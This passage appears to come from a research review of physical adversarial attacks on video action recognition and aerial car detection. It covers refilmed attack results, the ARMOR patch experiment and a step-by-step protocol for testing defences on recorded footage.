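Printing and filming made almost no difference. This supports testing defences by simulation, as long as the simulation follows the object's movement and perspective, as this one does. It doesn't support using ROA or AF for such tests, because they don't follow movement or perspective. The results may also come from only a few recordings. For example, the success rates of 28.2% and 23.1% would match 11 and 9 clips out of 39, so the two methods could differ by only two clips.

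Xia and colleagues also tested whether distorting their digital textures would weaken them. Changes in brightness, random noise and JPEG compression had little effect, while strong blur reduced the attack's success rate, especially when the task was to predict the next action. As a defence, blurring the input would take little computation, but it would also blur the action, and an attacker who knew about it could design a coarser texture.

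### Defences tested on film

Xia and colleagues tested no defences. A search found no defence of video action recognition that had been tested on refilmed attacks, though one may exist.

The search included evaluations from GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. GARD funded Lo and Patel's work on multiplicative attacks and Kinfu and Vidal's defences, but their experiments were digital. The same DARPA contract also supported *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which is about making attacks rather than defending video classifiers. The benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues is also digital. It decodes a video file, picks frames by a fixed rule and perturbs them, so no camera comes between the attack and the classifier.

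The closest example comes from object detection in aerial images. *ARMOR* (2026) tested a printed adversarial patch on the roof of a car, filmed from above. The undefended detector's confidence that there was a car fell to 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a detector with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 for one trained with ARMOR. The printed patch was nearly as effective as the digital one, despite its lower resolution and dependence on the surrounding light.

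The detectors were also tested under motion blur, using palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors because driving real cars fast in a small space would have been dangerous. ARMOR resisted the attacks in this test but performed worse than the other detectors when no patch was present.

This shows that a trained defence can keep some of its benefit in filmed footage. But finding a car is a different task from recognising an action over many frames. The attacker had the training data and the original pretrained model, but apparently not ARMOR's own weights, so a patch made for the defended detector might have lowered the 0.75 figure considerably.

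### How to run a recapture test

A recapture test runs the defended model on a recording of the attack. The recordings by Xia and colleagues are a good starting point because they show each scene without a texture, with the adversarial texture, and with a plain white patch of the same size in the same place. The white patch shows how much of the damage comes from covering the object. For an attack that uses a lamp, the equivalent controls would be steady light and random flickering of the same strength.

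Unlike an edited file and its original, two takes differ in more than the attack, because nobody performs an action exactly the same way twice. Suppose a model labels 90% of unattacked takes correctly and its errors fall at random. Of the actions it labels correctly in a first take, it would mislabel 10% in a second take with no attack. Counting these errors as attack successes would give even an ineffective attack a 10% success rate. Lamp attacks partly avoid this problem because the lamp can switch between steady light and the attack during a single take.

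A full test of a defence could go as follows:

1. Fix the defended model before filming.
2. Build one attack against the undefended model and another against the defended one, with the same effort. Both should include simulated changes in viewpoint, exposure, colour and blur, and the second should compute its gradients through the whole defence.
3. Film every action without an attack, with the plain control and with each attack. Mix up the order so that changes in daylight or tired performers don't affect one version more than the others.
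4. Use several cameras and lighting conditions, and keep at least one of each out of the design of the attack.
5. Film some of the unattacked scenes twice to measure how often the label changes by itself.
6. Report accuracy for each condition and union accuracy over all of them.

The second step matters most. A printed pattern designed for the undefended model may fail against the defended one only because patterns transfer poorly between networks, rather than because the defence works. Lo and Patel's black-box test had the same weakness.

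The filming would take considerable work but is feasible. Ten actions, five performers and two lighting conditions make 100 scenes. Each scene needs an unattacked take, a control and two attacks, which makes 400 takes, plus the repeats. Three cameras filming at the same time would produce 1,200 clips from the 400 takes, but clips of the same take aren't independent, so the uncertainty would still be roughly that of 100 videos. More performers and rooms would improve the test more than extra cameras would.

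Drawing the same attacks digitally into the unattacked recordings would also be useful. If the defended model is about as accurate on the drawn attacks as on the filmed ones, researchers could test later defences mostly by simulation and film only a small sample as a check.
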